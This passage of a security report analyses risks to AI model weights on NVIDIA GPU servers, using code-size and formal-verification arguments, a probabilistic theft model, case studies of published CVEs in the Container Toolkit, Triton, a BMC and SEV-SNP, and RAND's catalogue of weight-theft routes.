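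Even when all code is searched with equal effort, a tool that detects only a few kinds of error can give misleading results. Chou and colleagues give the example of a well-structured program that requests memory only twice and fails to check one of the requests, for an error rate of 50%. A clumsier program of the same length makes 100 such requests and fails to check ten. Its error rate is 10%, although it has ten times as many errors.

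Few vendors publish how many hours they spend looking for flaws, so owners can rarely adjust public vulnerability counts for search effort. Owners can instead search for flaws themselves, and AI tools make that effort easier to standardise. An owner could give the same model the same budget for Linux, NVIDIA's open kernel modules and the serving program, then compare the confirmed flaws. GSP firmware would need a separate comparison, because finding flaws in machine code takes more work than finding them in source code.

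### Critical Linux flaws under a microkernel

How much damage a flaw can do depends on the system's architecture, which size and history don't measure. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined critical Linux CVEs one by one and considered what would have happened if the same functions had run on the microkernel seL4, with drivers and file systems outside the kernel. They concluded that this design would have eliminated 40% of the flaws and left only 4% at full severity. The other 56% would still have existed but done less harm.

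This is some of the most direct evidence that a small kernel improves security, because it concerns actual flaws rather than line counts. But there are good objections to the method:

- The comparison is between a real system, with all its mistakes, and an imagined one. A complete operating system built on seL4 would have flaws of its own, and the study could not count those.
- Each verdict is a judgement about a system that nobody had built, and Heiser helped to create seL4. Independent reviewers might have classified some of the flaws differently.
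- The sample consists of recorded CVEs with high severity scores, so it has the same biases as other vulnerability counts.

Despite these objections, there is probably some benefit, because confining a faulty network driver to its own process clearly protects the rest of the machine.

The figures are harder to apply to model weights, because a GPU driver that runs in its own process still controls the GPU that holds the weights. For an owner worried about theft, some flaws that the design makes less severe would be as serious as before.

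### What a comparison by size can support

Wang and Oswald accept that less code usually means less risk, but they call it unreasonable to compare two designs by size alone. They also mention efforts to write the trusted software in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Such a rewrite could remove many flaws without making the code any smaller.

Defects per line do not always increase with program size. According to figures Kauer cites, projects with fewer than 100,000 lines have half as many defects per line as those with more than 500,000. If this pattern held generally, a program with 20 times as much code would have about 40 times as many defects. But Linux grew by a factor of 2.6 between 2003 and 2011, while its faults per line fell by more than half. The programmers, tools and review process can evidently matter more than size.

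Size is a better guide to how much work it takes to check a system than to how many new vulnerabilities will be found in it. Someone has to read, test or analyse each line, whether or not it contains a flaw. At 200 lines an hour, a rate chosen for illustration, one person could read the 11,688 lines of the safeL4 microkernel in about 58 hours. The 2.4 million lines of kernel and driver on an NVIDIA server would take 12,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. The microkernel's small size doesn't show that it is better written, but it does make it realistic for an owner to check.

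Shin and colleagues also use lines of code to estimate how much work inspection takes, though they call this a partial estimate. A thousand lines of register definitions take less thought to inspect than a thousand lines of memory management. AI reduces the work of reviewing each line, but a larger codebase still takes more computing time, and people still have to confirm the flaws the AI finds.

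If two designs do the same job and the same people will review both, the smaller one will get a more thorough review for the same money, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer flaws today.

### Formal verification

The usual link between code size and flaws does not hold for formally verified code. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Testing can't do this because it tries only some of the possible inputs.

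The expected number of flaws in a system is the sum over its components:

*F* = *d*₁*S*₁ + *d*₂*S*₂ + … + *dₙSₙ*

Removing code from a component reduces its size. Verifying it with a proof lowers its number of flaws per thousand lines to nearly zero for the kinds of flaw the proof rules out, however large the component is. A verified component of 100,000 lines could therefore have fewer flaws of those kinds than an unverified component of 1,000 lines.

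The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved in 2009 that the code behaves as its specification requires. The proof assumed that other parts of the machine, including the hardware and the code that starts the kernel, work correctly, so an error there could still break the system's security.

For a long time, only small programs were practical to verify. The work on seL4 took 20 person-years. At the same effort per line, verifying 2.4 million lines of kernel and driver code would take about 5,500 person-years. Kauer's argument for a small trusted computing base rested partly on this limit.

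AI is reducing the effort that formal verification takes. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to patch bugs it had found before it could complete the proofs. If the effort keeps falling, owners will have less reason to treat a large component as impossible to check.

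The proofs establish less than full correctness, however. For one RISC-V library, they show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors can still send secrets to the wrong place.

A GPU driver would be much harder to verify than most libraries. It handles many requests at once, and its correct behaviour depends on hardware and firmware that NVIDIA doesn't fully document. Proving that the driver never exposes one program's GPU memory to another would require a precise model of how the GPU controls access to memory. NVIDIA could write that model and verify its own firmware, but an outside owner would have to reconstruct both from incomplete information.

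Verifying only the smallest component does little to reduce the expected number of defects in the whole system. Suppose a system has a kernel of 10,000 lines and a driver of 935,000, and unverified code has one defect per thousand lines. Verifying the kernel lowers the expected number of defects from 945 to 935. An inventory should therefore list verified and unverified lines separately and state which property each proof covers. For example, a proof that rules out memory errors in a library that reads weight files prevents one kind of attack on that library but does not remove any defects from the driver.

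## From component counts to the risk of stolen weights

An estimate of how many flaws a server contains doesn't tell its owner how likely someone is to steal the weights. A flaw in one component leads to theft only if four conditions hold:

1. The attacker can reach the component with input of their choosing.
2. The attacker has a working exploit for the flaw.
3. The exploit leads to a position from which the weights are readable.
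4. The attacker can move the weights off the server.

A company that maintains GPU servers for a financial firm raised the first condition on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. The servers, some with eight H100s or eight A100s, have no outside network connection. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8, but an attacker must already be running a program on the machine to exploit it, so the company asked whether it had to patch at all. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers the same flaw and recommends that operators of shared machines, where outsiders run their own programs, patch first. On the closed network, few people other than staff can meet the first condition, and anyone who does would still have to carry the weights out of the building.

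The fourth condition depends on bandwidth. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), assumes that leading models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but nine days at 10 megabits per second. A server that returns only text needs little outgoing bandwidth, so its owner can cap outgoing traffic to allow time to notice a theft.

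### Three factors per component

A simple model gives each component a probability of letting an attacker read the weights over some period, such as a year:

*p* = *a* × *f* × *w*

- *a* is the chance that the attacker can reach the component.
- *f* is the chance that an attacker who can reach it has a working exploit.
- *w* is the chance that a successful exploit gives access to the weights.

If the components are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives the weights away is:

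*R* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the values of (1 − *p*) for all the components. The following values are invented to show how the model works:

| Component | *a* | *f* | *w* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-mode driver | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| Container toolkit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| BMC | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5% |

*R* is then 1 − 0.946 × 0.955 × 0.985, or about 11%. The BMC has the highest chance of containing a usable flaw but contributes least to the total, because few attackers can reach it.

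The probability of the fourth condition is about the same whichever component the attacker breaks, so it can stay outside the product as a single multiplier. If the attacker has a 50% chance of getting the weights out unnoticed, the risk of theft is 5.5%.

If the owner halves *f* for the driver, perhaps by removing half of its code, *R* falls to 8.5%. If the owner instead cuts the toolkit's reach from 0.5 to 0.1, by no longer running strangers' containers on most machines, *R* falls to 7.7%. This comparison favors the second option somewhat, because it cuts the toolkit's reach by 80% but the driver's *f* by only 50%. Halving the toolkit's reach would lower *R* only to 8.9%. However, an owner can change who runs containers on a machine by changing a policy, whereas halving a GPU driver would take years of engineering.

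In the model, lines of code, closed bytes and past CVEs are evidence about *f*, and interface counts are evidence about *a*. None of them measures *w*, which depends on where the component sits and how the owner has configured the machine.

*R* is unreliable as an absolute figure. If all three values of *p* are half what they should be, the true figure is 21%, and if they are double what they should be, it is 5.6%. The model is better for comparing changes to one server than for reporting that server's risk.

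### Why the components are not independent

Multiplying the terms assumes that success against one component is independent of success against another. In practice, a skilled attacker is more likely than a novice to succeed against all of them. *R* would be lowest, at the driver's 5.4%, if every attacker who could break the toolkit or the BMC could also break the driver, and highest, at the sum of 11.4%, if no attacker could break more than one component. These limits hold as long as the three values of *p* are right.

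Flaws that do harm only in combination cause a larger error. Suppose a component has two flaws, neither of which exposes the weights on its own. In the model, *w* is zero for each, so they add nothing to the estimated risk. But if an attacker who can reach the component has a 0.3 chance of exploiting each flaw, and exploiting both has a 0.9 chance of exposing the weights, the true chance of exposure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 8.1%.

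GPUBreach, an attack from the University of Toronto, combines a hardware weakness with software flaws. As Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes it, an ordinary GPU program causes errors in the GPU's memory chips, which let it read and write all of that memory. The attack then uses memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host. According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, it works even with the IOMMU on. An assessor who looked only at the driver might have dismissed those bugs as out of an ordinary program's reach, and a count of code would not include the memory chips.

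The first half of the attack could be enough to steal weights if the model and the hostile program share a GPU. But the researchers used GDDR6 memory, and the H100 has a different type, so the result doesn't show that an H100 server is vulnerable.

Alsawaf looked for combinations of flaws in his July 2026 triage that could give an attacker full control when none of the flaws did so alone, and found no established case. The most plausible pair was a leak of kernel memory and a use-after-free flaw in network bridging, but an attack using both would have required several steps that nobody had shown to work.

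Treating the GPUs in an eight-GPU server as independent components causes the opposite problem and overstates the risk, because all eight run the same firmware and share its flaws. If the firmware has a *p* of 1%, this method gives 7.7%, when the right answer is still about 1%.

### An eight-GPU server in two set-ups

The table below collects the earlier counts for a server with eight H100s. "Ordinary" means bare metal, and "confidential" means a confidential VM with all eight GPUs.

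| Component | Source lines | Closed bytes | Interfaces | CVEs | Ordinary | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program (Triton) | Not counted | None | Requests from remote users | 65 | In | In |
| Container Toolkit | Not counted | None | Container images and their settings | At least 3 | In | In |
| CUDA libraries | Closed | Not measured | Calls from the serving program | 41 for the whole CUDA Toolkit | In | In |
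| Kernel-mode driver | 935,000 | None in the open version | `ioctl` requests, not counted | 20 to 90 in one bulletin | In | In |
| Host kernel | 1.5 million | None | System calls, devices, network | 75 to 100 in one release | In | Out |
| Guest kernel | Up to 1.5 million | None | The same, plus input from the host | Up to 75 to 100 | Absent | In |
| GSP firmware | Equivalent to 1.2 million | 9.7 million, code only | 1,588 command types | No separate entry | In | In |
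| Board firmware | Closed | Not measured | Updates, start-up settings | 15 for DGX H100 firmware | In | Out |
| BMC | Partly closed | Not measured | Remote management | 9 for NVIDIA's own | In | Out |
| Processor firmware that isolates VMs | Not counted | Not measured | Calls from host and guests | Not counted | Not in use | In |

The counts in the CVE column cover different periods. Triton's 65 is a running total from stack.watch, and the CUDA, board and BMC figures are vuln.today's totals from July 2026. The kernel figure covers one release, and the driver figure covers one bulletin. The GSP sizes come from a 2022 file that predates H100 support in that driver line, so they indicate only scale.

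Having eight GPUs doesn't multiply the code, but it multiplies some interfaces, such as the register window on each GPU. The server also has switch chips that carry traffic between the GPUs, and their firmware has no published line count.

The GPU's control processors differ in which software can reach them. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel-mode driver, whereas the SEC2 security processor also accepts work from the user-mode driver inside an application. SEC2's firmware may be much smaller than the GSP's, so a ranking by size would place it below the GSP, but an ordinary program has a more direct route to SEC2.

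By size alone, the two set-ups look nearly identical. Each has up to 2.4 million lines of kernel and driver, plus the GSP firmware, because the guest kernel replaces the host's. The ranking changes much more when the adversary changes:

| Adversary | Components to examine first, ordinary | Components to examine first, confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user of the model | Serving program | Serving program |
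| Another customer's container on the same system | Container Toolkit, driver, host kernel | Container Toolkit, driver, guest kernel |
| Intruder on the management network | BMC, board firmware | None directly |
| Operator of the machine | Host kernel, board firmware, BMC | Guest kernel, GPU firmware, processor firmware |

Confidential computing therefore doesn't protect against the first adversary, though it helps a great deal against the last two. The second row applies only if two customers share a guest, which an owner can avoid.

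With the invented values, moving the server into a confidential VM removes the BMC from the base, which sets its *w* to zero and lowers *R* from 11% to 9.7%. If the owner also keeps other people's programs out of the guest, and this lowers *a* to 0.05 for both the driver and the toolkit, *R* drops to 1.8%. Keeping other people's programs off a bare-metal server would lower *R* to 3.3% without any encryption, so sole use of the machine accounts for most of the improvement. However, the example leaves out a hostile operator, the adversary confidential computing is designed to stop.

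### Container Toolkit escapes

Part of NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs with full privileges on the host machine. In 2024 the security firm Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw that let a hostile container take over the host. It disclosed another, CVE-2025-23266, in 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that on a machine shared between customers, an attacker could use the second flaw to read or alter other customers' data and models.

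The vulnerability had a CVSS score of 9.0. NVIDIA's description, which The Hacker News (2025) reproduces, lists "escalation of privileges, data tampering, information disclosure, and denial-of-service" as possible effects but doesn't mention models.

The toolkit is a small set of helper programs, and stack.watch listed one CVE for it, so neither its size nor its record suggested this. The 2025 flaw was a logic error about what a privileged program should accept from a container, so neither a memory-safe language nor a proof that the toolkit has no memory errors would have prevented it. Wiz needed only a three-line build recipe to make its hostile container.

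A third escape, CVE-2026-24260, followed in 2026. It depends on winning a race between a check and the use of what was checked, and vuln.today gives it a score of 8.5. With three serious escapes in three years, the toolkit is an exception to the pattern Neuhaus and colleagues found in Mozilla, where flaws rarely recurred in the same component. Wiz had an obvious reason to look there again, so search effort explains at least some of the repetition.

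How much these flaws matter depends on who can get a malicious container image onto the machine. Wiz notes that it makes no difference whether the machine is on the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. A company that builds all its own images is exposed mainly through its suppliers and developers. In a confidential VM, the toolkit runs inside the guest, so an escape from the container gives the attacker full control of the guest, which holds the weights. Wiz recommends separating customers with a stronger barrier than a container, such as separate virtual machines.

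### Flaws in Triton

The serving program is the component designed to take requests from strangers. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (2025) describes three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) that together could let a remote attacker without an account take complete control of the server. Wiz lists model theft first among the consequences.

The chain started with an error message that revealed the name of a piece of internal memory. Most reviewers would give such a leak low priority by itself. But a separate feature failed to check who owned the memory it was using, and together the two flaws let an attacker read and write the server's private data. As in the two-flaw example, the three-factor model fails here because scoring each flaw alone would miss most of the danger.

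Other researchers also found flaws in the same program. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one from the Pwn2Own hacking contest. It also required no login, and an attacker could combine it with other flaws to gain full administrator rights.

Because the serving program holds the weights, *w* is close to 1 in both set-ups. An owner could also put *a* close to 1 for a server that accepts public requests, though a separate gateway that checks and rewrites requests before they reach Triton would lower *a*.

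CVE-2026-24233, which vuln.today lists with a score of 8.4, is a flaw in how TensorRT-LLM loads model weights. It could let a malicious model file run code on the server. The flaw is a much greater concern for a service that loads files from its customers than for a company that loads only its own model.

### The exploited BMC flaw

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software from the firmware maker AMI. It let an attacker bypass the login and gain full control of the BMC. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* dates the disclosure to 11 March 2025 and gives a CVSS score of 10.0. In June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

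Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that this flaw is the first in a BMC to enter CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Eclypsium, the security firm that found the flaw, says an attacker could use it to manage the server remotely, install malicious software beneath the operating system, alter the board firmware, and move on to other machines on the management network. The firm sells products for this problem, and it warns of dangers to AI data centres but doesn't report an attack on one. CISA's notice doesn't identify the attackers or their targets.

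The flaw is still the clearest argument against relying on NVIDIA's product list. vuln.today found no NVIDIA-related flaws in CISA's catalogue, but this one is in an AMI product, so an inventory of NVIDIA software would miss it even on a server with NVIDIA GPUs.

On a bare-metal server, an attacker who controls the BMC must still go through the board firmware and the kernel to read the weights, which is why the worked example gave the BMC a lower *w*. If they are in a confidential VM, the attacker could stop or destroy the server but should not be able to read the weights.

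Most data centres keep BMCs on a separate network, and *a* depends on how well that network is isolated. Censys found some BMC login pages on the open internet. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that a customer who rented a bare-metal cloud server could leave malicious BMC firmware behind for the next customer, so renting a whole machine may not protect someone from the machine's previous tenants.

### The 2026 SEV-SNP guest escape

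CVE-2026-53360, one of the four serious flaws in Alsawaf's triage, could let a guest take over its host, the reverse of the attack SEV-SNP protects against. *CVE-2026-53360 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how a malicious guest could corrupt the host kernel's memory. In one run, a researcher's test guest triggered 73 memory-error warnings in a host kernel equipped with a checking tool.

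Roth's (2026) *KVM*, a patch for the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, closed the hole by adding four lines to a file of more than 3,700. The size of the fix is slightly misleading, since the patch was the first of 24 in a series and its description mentions "a slew of other flaws". But the whole file is only about 0.25% of the 1.5 million kernel lines on a typical server.

What the flaw costs depends on where the weights are:

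- **In an ordinary VM on the same host**, they are exposed. The attacker rents a confidential VM, takes over the host kernel and reads the neighbour's memory.
- **In another confidential VM**, they are still encrypted, and the attacker would need a further flaw in the guest kernel, the GPU's protections or SEV-SNP itself.

The flaw was in code that a host needs only if it offers SEV-SNP guests. Supporting confidential computing therefore added risk for any neighbours who weren't using it. Per-component scores for the host kernel can't capture this, because *w* for the same flaw depends on the victim's set-up.

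### Were these small components?

Only the Container Toolkit is clearly small. These sources give no line count for Triton. BMC software, which often includes its own copy of Linux, could run to millions of lines. The SEV-SNP flaw was in a small part of the largest component on the server, and GPUBreach relied on bugs in the large GPU driver.

These cases suggest that size is a poor way to choose between components, because flaws in the toolkit had consequences as serious as flaws in the kernel. They don't support the idea that small components are especially dangerous. The toolkit, the BMC and the host kernel all have high privilege and an interface open to someone less trusted. Triton has only ordinary privilege, but it holds the weights and takes requests from strangers.

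The five cases were chosen because they became well known, so they can't establish a rate. Wiz and Eclypsium publicise flaws in the products they specialise in, and a flaw in GSP firmware would be harder for either company to find. None of the five cases is known to have led to the theft of a model's weights.

### Routes that don't depend on the server's code

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and AI company staff, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. The last column below gives this report's own judgement about each category.

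| RAND's category | Routes | Example | Would less trusted code on the server help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw before the owner patches it | Yes |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Little |
| Undermining access control | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a login system | Partly |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | No |
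| AI-specific routes | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Partly |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on a cable | Little |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in | No |
| Supply chain | 3 | A compromised supplier | Partly |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | No |

About eight of the 38 attack routes on RAND's list depend mainly on a flaw in software, and some of those concern login systems elsewhere in the company. That fifth of the routes doesn't measure code's share of the risk, because some routes are far more common than others. For example, exploiting unpatched software is routine, but the list also includes a military takeover.

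RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. An engineer with permission to copy the weights meets all four conditions without exploiting a vulnerability. Confidential computing can keep the cloud provider's staff out, but the weight owner's staff decide which software the key service will accept, and one of them could approve a version that copies the weights. Requiring two people to approve each version would reduce this risk more than removing lines of code from the driver.

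RAND also mentions that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. It cites the 2023 leak of Meta's language model and the leak of a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak is known to have involved a flaw in a driver, a kernel or firmware.

The model can include these routes as one more term. If *N* is the chance that an attacker gets the weights without exploiting the server, the total is:

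1 − (1 − *R*)(1 − *N*)

With *R* at 11% and an invented *N* of 20%, the total is 29%. Halving the driver's *f* lowers it to 27%, and halving *N* lowers it to 20%. The larger *N* is, the less any change to the server's code can lower the total. An owner without an estimate of *N* therefore can't tell whether work on the trusted computing base is the best use of a security budget.

In practice, *N* and *R* overlap. A stolen password for the management network raises *a* for the BMC from near zero to near one, and a bribed employee can start a program on a machine that outsiders can't reach. The company with the closed network would have the same problem. Only an attacker who is already inside can exploit its driver flaw, but RAND lists several ways to get someone inside.

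RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI models and finds 44 routes by which it could leak. Weights are a large file that an owner can guard, but some of this know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The size of a server's trusted computing base has no effect on either kind of leak.

### Attackers with undisclosed flaws

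Someone defending code size as a measure could reply that these cases are the wrong test because they involve reported flaws, which an owner can patch. A state intelligence agency may keep a stock of unreported flaws, known as zero-days, and having less code might be one of the few defences left against such an attacker.

The premise is plausible. RAND lists direct access to zero-days at scale as one of its 38 routes. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also argues that the cost of developing one exploit overstates what an attack costs a state, because the state has already paid to build the capability and can reuse it. But its experts disagreed more about zero-days at scale than about most other routes.

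The rise in Linux CVEs adds some support. Linux Magazine notes that some of the newly found flaws may have been there for years, so an agency that searched hard enough could have found them earlier and kept them secret.

Even when a flaw is disclosed responsibly, customers have no official fix to install until the vendor publishes one. By Wiz's dates, NVIDIA published its fix for the 2025 toolkit flaw 59 days after the report, and the Triton fixes after 81 days.

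Whether this makes size matter more depends on how large the stock is. Suppose an attacker holds, on average, λ usable undisclosed flaws per million lines, scattered at random. The chance of holding at least one for a component of *S* million lines is:

*f* = 1 − e^(−λ*S*)

The two values of λ below are invented:

| Component | λ = 0.4 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of 935,000 lines | 31% | 99% |
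| The same driver at half the size | 17% | 90% |
| A component of 11,688 lines, like the safeL4 microkernel | 0.5% | 6% |

Halving the driver's code nearly halves the modest attacker's chance of success but barely changes the well-stocked attacker's, because that attacker probably has another flaw to use in the remaining half. Only shrinking the driver to roughly the size of a microkernel makes much difference to both. The reply therefore supports designs such as Honeycomb, which try to remove the driver from the trusted computing base, much more strongly than it supports trimming the driver.

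Assuming that flaws are scattered at random can also give code size too much weight, because an agency chooses where to search and gets the most use from a flaw in software that many targets run. NVIDIA's driver and its Container Toolkit are both installed on many AI servers, so the toolkit could attract as much attention as the driver despite being far smaller.

If *f* is close to 1 for every large component, the owner has to lower the other two factors. With *f* at 0.99, the driver in the worked example has a *p* of 18%. If the owner lets only the serving program use the GPU, the driver's reach falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and *p* falls to 1.8%, even though the attacker still has the exploit. A state might restore some of that reach by recruiting an employee or tampering with a supplier's software, so the owner would have to make those routes harder too.
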